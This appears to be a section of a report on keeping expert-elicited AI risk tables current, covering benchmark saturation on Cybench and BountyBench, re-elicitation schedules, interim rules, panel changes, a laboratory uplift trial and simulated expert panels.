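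The label "state of the art" went out of date first. Opus 4.5 was on the market before the December report came out, so a reader who took the state-of-the-art results as a description of current AI was using results for too low a capability level. In seven of the nine scenarios, the modellers estimated more harm at the October 2025 level than without AI, and significantly more again at saturation. Labelling each level by its task or score, with a date for the model that had reached it, would have prevented this mistake without a new panel.

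A more serious problem was that the tables could not distinguish between models whose abilities exceeded what Cybench could measure. Anthropic said its internal testing of Opus 4.6 had shown abilities that its cyber benchmarks did not capture. According to the *Cybench* page, Mythos Preview also solved every task it attempted, so the Cybench columns would give the same estimates for both models.

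The top row of the human panel's ransomware estimates can at least serve as a lower bound for a stronger model, because the panel's estimate of total harm rose steadily with task difficulty. But the simulated experts' estimate of total harm for the same scenario sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, so the top rows of the eight scenarios without a human panel may not be safe lower bounds.

During the ten months of overrun under the 12-month rule, a user might therefore have needed a row that didn't exist. The overrun doesn't show that the probabilities in the existing rows were wrong for that long.

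### The columns that depend on BountyBench

Cybench may also have been the less important of the two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found that the experts' estimates rose more sharply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench, but they couldn't tell why. BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it informs, or its five chosen tasks may simply span a wider range of difficulty.

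The structure of the ransomware model gives another reason to watch BountyBench. If AI made the two steps tied to Cybench certain to succeed, the chance of a complete attack would rise by a factor of 1/(0.65 × 0.80), or about 1.9. For the three steps tied to BountyBench, the factor would be about 4.8. BountyBench also informs the number of gangs and the number of attacks, which have no such upper limit. (Cybench informs the damage per attack, which has none either.)

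The leading BountyBench score in SaferAI's report is 12.5%, from OpenAI's o3 running in Codex. SaferAI treated that as the state of the art in October 2025, although o3 had been available since April. The October level combines a Cybench score from a September model with a BountyBench score from a model about five months older. If newer models were already better at finding real software flaws, the level was too low for half of the ransomware risk model from the start.

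Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 report results on Cybench and another security test called CyberGym, but not on BountyBench. A rule that relied on these cards would have had no new BountyBench score to compare with its threshold, so the trigger would not have fired, however capable the models were.

If the owner had counted a score still missing after 30 days as a crossing, the trigger would have fired on 24 December 2025, a month after Opus 4.5 was released. The owner's first step would then have been to commission a BountyBench run. The instructions would need to specify whether the model should detect, exploit or patch flaws, because BountyBench tests all three and these abilities may improve at different rates.

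If the new BountyBench score were still near 12.5%, the owner could keep the BountyBench columns and replace only the Cybench ones. If it were near the maximum, almost the whole table would need replacing. A 6-month expiry date would have required someone to check by June 2026, which is an advantage over a trigger based only on Cybench.

### What an owner could have known in October 2025

The comparison of the five rules relies on hindsight, since anyone who knows that Opus 4.5 scored 82% can see that a trigger at 80% would have worked. A fairer test is to ask which rule an owner would have chosen in October 2025.

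By then, Claude models had gone from 20% in February to 55% at the end of September according to the leaderboard, or 60% according to Anthropic. If the odds of success had kept growing at the same rate, a model would have reached 93% in about August 2026 by the leaderboard's figure, or June 2026 by Anthropic's. An owner could reasonably have expected a 6-month table published in December to expire in time, but Opus 4.6 reached 93% four to six months before those dates.

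A trigger doesn't need such a forecast to set its firing date, but setting its threshold does require an estimate of how fast scores rise. With three months for the panel and three for the gap between releases, the earlier formula would have put the threshold at 83% using the leaderboard's figure and 81% using Anthropic's. Opus 4.5 scored 82%, so the lower threshold would have fired in November, but the higher one not until February. Whether the owner got any warning would therefore have depended on a five-point disagreement about Sonnet 4.5's score.

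Scores rose in jumps, so a small change in the threshold would have changed the date it was reached only near 82%. On the scores Anthropic first published, any threshold from 61% to 82% would have been reached in November, and any from 83% to 93% in February. An owner who doubts the estimate of speed should therefore choose a threshold well inside a likely gap between models. Here, 70% would have been reached on the same day as 80% and, unlike 80%, would still have been met after Opus 4.5's score was revised to 79%.

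One benchmark still can't show which rule is best in general. The pilot and the full models share a saturation date, so they amount to one test with two starting points. Cybench is also an obvious example to choose because it saturated so quickly. If Opus 4.6 had arrived in August 2026, as the leaderboard's trend suggested, the 6-month rule would have allowed no use of the tables after saturation, and the 12-month rule about four months.

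The cost of the overrun is also unknown. Nobody has shown that a table kept past saturation led to a bad decision.

After Mythos Preview appeared, SaferAI's researchers acknowledged that relying on two benchmarks as indicators was probably the main limitation of their approach. They were working on adding tests in simulated networks, analysis of what models do during tests, and records of real incidents, but gave no revised estimates. In October 2026, the December 2025 tables are four months past a 6-month expiry date and two months short of a 12-month one.

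## Running the re-elicitation

Once an expiry date passes or a trigger fires, the owner of a risk table has to decide how much of it to replace, what people should use in the meantime and who should supply the new numbers. The illustrative schedule below adds a month of preparation to the eight weeks that SaferAI's panel took.

| Week | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Find the factors in doubt, choose the level of revision, announce the interim rule |
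| 2–4 | Invite experts, test the wording of the questions, close the evidence file |
| 5–7 | First round, with control questions and the old answers hidden |
| 8 | Discussion, with the old answers and reasons shown |
| 9–10 | Second round, including late evidence |
| 11 | Calculate the results and have an outsider check them |
| 12 | Publish the table, its next expiry date and its triggers |

Someone has to be employed to start week 1 of the re-elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and concludes that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models. A research group that publishes a table at the end of a grant may have neither the staff nor the money to replace it.

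### How much to replace

A trigger usually shows which factors to recheck. If Cybench saturates, for example, the columns of the ransomware table that use it are in doubt. When a table has only passed its expiry date, the analyst has to find those factors by reading the experts' written reasons and marking every one that no longer holds.

| What is wrong | Revision | Work for each expert, per round |
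| --- | --- | --- |
| A survey figure is old, or the benchmark's maintainers have corrected a task | Correct the data | None |
| The link between score and harm has changed for some factors | Re-elicit those columns | 5 estimates per factor |
| Models have passed the top row, or the benchmark no longer measures the skill | Add rows, or rebuild on a new indicator | Up to 50 estimates |

The first level is the equivalent of nuclear maintenance and the last is an upgrade, which outsiders should review.

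Correcting the data behind an estimate can leave it unclear whether and how the estimate should change. Suppose the chance of initial access is 60% without AI, and an expert puts it at 75% with AI. A better survey then lowers the 60% to 50%. The expert may have meant that AI adds 15 points, which would now give 65%, or that it multiplies the chance by 1.25, which would give 62.5%. The expert may also have judged the 75% directly, so that it stays the same. If the written reason doesn't show which the expert meant, the analyst has to ask.

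A panel that adds rows to a table should also answer at least one of the old rows again. For example, a panel that adds two rows above Frog WAF should also repeat the Frog WAF row. If the new experts say 70% where the old ones said 55%, their higher rows can't be combined with the old table, and the owner has to re-elicit the whole column.

Rebuilding on a new benchmark takes work before any expert sees a question. In SaferAI's method, as Murray and colleagues describe it, researchers order a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, pick some at even intervals, and swap a task for its neighbour when that makes the set more varied. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways, the researchers merged the rankings, and a cybersecurity expert ranked some of the tasks as a check.

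The owner should also find an AI model that has scores on both benchmarks and ask the panel for estimates about it twice, once using each benchmark. The two sets of estimates should nearly match. When SaferAI ran a similar check on its simulated experts, their estimates using Cybench and BountyBench differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Human experts might be less consistent, and a large gap would mean that changing the benchmark had changed the estimates.

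### What to use in the meantime

Until the new table is ready, the owner has four options. The figures below are illustrations for an old estimate of 55%.

| Interim rule | What the reader gets | Main cost | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the old number as a lower bound | "At least 55%" | No upper limit | A developer who treats it as 55% |
| Widen the range | 35–71% | Readers can pick the end they like | Whoever makes the decision |
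| Assume a cautious value | 75% | Delayed models and higher premiums | Possible victims, and the developer's rivals |
| Suspend decisions that rest on it | No number | Up to 12 weeks of waiting | Whoever gains from the status quo |

A lower bound such as "at least 55%" makes sense when a model has passed the top row and nothing else has changed. It is wrong if defences have improved, because the true chance may then be below 55%. It is also of little use to a company that restricts models at 60%, because the true chance could be on either side of that threshold.

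Widening the range is more honest, but the owner needs a rule for how far to widen it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes one that could work. It divides an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The lower end of the range is the certainty that the event will happen, and the upper end is that share plus ignorance. An analyst who considers an expert only partly reliable multiplies both certainties by that reliability and adds the amount removed to ignorance.

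The chance that an expired table is still sound can stand in for its reliability. If one table in 12 goes stale each month, as assumed earlier, a table that expires after 3.5 months and is replaced eight weeks later has a 64% chance of still being sound when it is replaced. The 55% becomes shares of 0.35 for, 0.29 against and 0.36 unassigned, which gives a range from 35% to 71%. This range is probably too wide, because a stale table is still some evidence. Lohn wrote the method for risks where ignorance dominates, such as AI catastrophe, and he thinks ordinary probability often suits cyberattacks, which happen often enough to be counted.

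Every expert on the old panel gave a highest plausible figure, so cautious values are already available. But using that figure for every factor at once makes the total too high. If the number of gangs, the number of attacks, the five elicited steps and the damage are each 20% above the best guess, the yearly total is 4.3 times as high. A high percentile of the total from the risk model's random samples is a better choice. A cautious value also gives the developer a reason to want the panel finished quickly, whereas with a lower bound the developer gains from delay.

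Whether suspension is the safest rule depends on the decision. Suspension holds back a model that a company is deciding whether to release, but it also keeps a model on sale while the company decides whether to withdraw it. The owner should therefore state what happens to the model during the suspension.

For a decision that is hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the cautious value is the best of the four rules. An insurer who can change premiums next month can accept the wider range. If the indicator has failed, for example because models have memorised the benchmark's answers, the owner can't tell which row to start from, so suspension is the only rule they can still apply.

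Whichever rule applies, it should replace extensions rather than add to them. At the same assumed rate, one eight-week extension raises the chance that a 3.5-month table is stale from 25% to 36%, a second to 45% and a third to 53%. Each extension adds only 8 to 11 percentage points, but after three the table is more likely stale than not.

### Returning experts, new experts and old answers

Changing the panel can change the numbers a lot. Two groups of experts answered the questions in SaferAI's malware pilot, and Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points on a typical question. That is about two thirds of the difference between the lowest and highest rows of the illustrative malware table. If an owner had used the first group one year and the second the next, the table would have looked badly out of date even if nothing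 had happened in between.

This is a strong reason to bring back the same people. But returning experts may defend their old numbers, and they will probably still have any misunderstanding they shared the first time. Comparing the two groups doesn't measure either effect. A mixed panel limits both risks. On a panel of nine, six experts could return and three could be new at each renewal, so that the whole panel is replaced after three renewals.

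The scarcity of experts is another reason to bring back earlier participants. At SaferAI's acceptance rate of 21%, renewing the table every 3.5 months with new people each time would require almost 150 invitations a year, in a field where few people know both AI and cybercrime. Filling three seats takes about 14 invitations. Some returning experts will drop out, though perhaps not many. When the Forecasting Research Institute went back to 77 forecasters after three months, 65 answered again, but its survey probably took much less work than a full SaferAI panel, which can take up to a month part-time.

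The next choice is whether to show experts the old answers, which could anchor them by pulling their new estimates towards the old numbers. Murray and colleagues worry about this in their own reviews, where experts saw a finished baseline before commenting on it. In one encouraging test, SaferAI falsified three of a model's twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But he was one person, and a slightly outdated number is harder to spot than a false one.

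Experts move towards the numbers they see. In the ransomware panel, the spread of the answers shrank by about a quarter between the first and second rounds, by Lorenz and Fritz's measure. The owner should therefore hide the old answers in the first round and show them in the discussion, when an expert who has moved from 55% to 70% can explain why. The old answers may also remind the panel of an argument that everyone has forgotten.

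Tired experts are another source of bad numbers. Over two rounds, each expert in the ransomware panel gave 400 numbers and 100 written reasons. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another expert gave the same number for every level of capability. These answers may not be mistakes, but an analyst who checks answers as they arrive can ask about them while the expert still remembers the reasoning. It also helps to spread the work over several weeks, as SaferAI did, and to put the most doubtful columns first.

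### Separating new evidence from a new panel

A control question can show how much of a change comes from the panel. Suppose that in March a panel put the chance of success at one attack step at 10%, and that in October a new panel of nine puts it at 16%. (All the numbers in this example are illustrations.) Before the October experts open the new evidence, they answer the old question from the March file alone, and their average is 12%. The move then splits into two parts:

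$$16-10=(12-10)+(16-12)=2+4.$$

Two of the six points come from the change in the panel and the other four from the evidence. By this estimate, the March experts would now say about 14%.

If a company restricts models when the estimated risk reaches 15%, its decision depends on which panel it uses, because the new panel's estimate is 16% and the old panel's is 14%. There is no better reason to trust one panel than the other, so the owner should publish both figures and say that the decision depends on who was asked. A company with a 12% threshold can ignore the difference, since both estimates are above it.

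The four-point effect of new evidence is more reliable than the two-point panel effect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of six points, the difference between the averages of two nine-person panels has a standard error of $6\sqrt{2/9}$, or 2.8 points, so the panel effect could easily be chance. The four points come from the same nine people answering twice. If their individual changes have a standard deviation of three points, the standard error is $3/\sqrt9$, or 1 point. Even a small panel can therefore measure the effect of new evidence fairly well, provided that each expert answers both questions.

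The method's weakness is hindsight. An expert who has read about AI-assisted attacks all summer can't fully set aside what they have learned since March, so their control answer will probably drift towards their current one. That would make the panel effect look too large and the evidence effect too small. Returning experts provide a check because their March answers are on file. If the estimates of the six who return have risen by four points on average, the split between the two effects is probably about right.

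### What forecasters changed after a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a revision of this kind around a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main measure was the share who completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells.

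Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by up to about ten points or raising it by up to about seven. This rules out the jump most respondents expected, but not a small benefit.

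The forecasters had also estimated the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the result and answered again. The post's summary says that most respondents slightly lowered their forecasts, but by its own counts, fewer than half did.

| | All who answered twice (65) | Most accurate about the trial (15) |
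| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowered the forecast | 26 | 6 |
| Left it unchanged | 30 | 8 |
| Raised it | 9 | 1 |
| Median before | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Median after | 0.2% | 0.10% |

The fall is unlikely to be random inconsistency. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would happen about 0.6% of the time. A change of panel can't explain the fall either, because the medians come from the same people.

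Some of the change in the estimates may have come from respondents seeing one another's forecasts before they answered again, rather than from the trial result. The range of their answers narrowed considerably. The most accurate forecasters had the least reason to be surprised by the trial, yet 40% of them lowered their estimates, the same share as in the whole group. The institute could have separated the two effects by showing a random half of the respondents only the trial result.

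How much a table's owner gains from re-asking depends on the decision. The median fell by a third, which matters if the decision threshold is 0.25% but not if it is 1%. The forecasters had expected the AI group's success rate to be about five times what it was. An owner who therefore divided the outbreak risk by five too would have arrived at 0.06%, far below the forecasters' own revised estimate. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak, and that one trial of mid-2025 models was weak evidence about 2028.

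The institute also asked respondents to estimate in advance the outbreak risk implied by a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These answers form a small risk table with the trial result as its indicator, much like the conditional estimates in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. When a repeat trial's results come out, the table's owner can read off a provisional figure the same day, then ask the panel to check it.

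### Simulated experts for quick updates

A language model can answer all 50 questions much faster than a human panel. SaferAI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity experts, has it answer as each of them, and averages the results. Before relying on them, SaferAI's researchers checked that the simulated experts could predict which Cybench tasks take people longest, and that their risk estimates rose with AI capability and responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders. The researchers also compared the simulated experts with the two human groups from the malware pilot and found close agreement with one group.

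For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound, since halving three quantities divides the total by eight, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in yearly harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because one model simulated all five.

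Lorenz and Fritz ran a broader test with five models. They hid one AI system's benchmark score and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. On three cyber benchmarks, the estimates of the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean. This shows that language models can reason about benchmark scores, but a risk table needs estimates of harm, which can't be checked against known answers.

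Most of the accuracy in that test came from knowing which AI systems the scores belonged to, so a simulated panel may do worse with a system released after its own training ended. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than all the others. Both findings matter for re-elicitation because new, unusually strong models set off many triggers.

Simulated panels are more useful for measuring change than for setting levels. In another experiment, Lorenz and Fritz repeated an older expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, then added observations published after the original. GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. No human panel answered with the same new observations, so nobody can say whether the fall was the right size, but an owner could use its direction and the affected quantities to decide which estimates to review.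 An owner could run the same model with the same questions every month, adding only the new evidence, and consult a few human experts when an estimate moves by more than a set amount.

This works only if the underlying model stays fixed. In the ransomware replication, the choice of language model changed the estimates by 4.4 points after discussion, while the choice of expert description changed them by only 0.5. Replacing the model is therefore like replacing the panel and calls for the same control question, so the owner first runs the new model on the old evidence. Using models from two developers is a sensible precaution, particularly when the table concerns one developer's products.

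In weeks 2–4, a simulated panel can also reveal badly worded questions. The ransomware questions gave a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, then asked about the size of the ransom. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two, instead of $550,000. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding such a problem before the first round takes almost no effort and may avoid having to ask nine busy people to start again in week 11.

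### Publishing the table and setting the next date

The owner should publish the new table with a list of every number that changed, giving the old value, the new value, the answer to the control question and the main reason. The old table should stay available, because people will want to know which numbers informed an earlier decision. The owner should also tell anyone who used the old table to set a threshold or a price that it has been replaced. Some reasons in a biology table could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure of risk models, which here could mean giving the full reasons to a few reviewers and a summary to everyone else.

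The new table's validity period starts when the evidence file closes in week 4, so a table valid for 3.5 months has about seven weeks left when it appears in week 12. The owner also has to reset the triggers, because scores are probably rising at a different rate than when the last table was made.

Finally, the owner records whether the old table had gone stale and uses this record to estimate how fast the next one will. Only the part of a change that comes from new evidence should count. In the example above, a company with a 15% threshold would record the March table as still sound, because new evidence alone would have moved the estimate only from 10% to 14%. Counting the full move to 16% would make tables seem to go stale faster than they do, and the owner would pay for panels too often.
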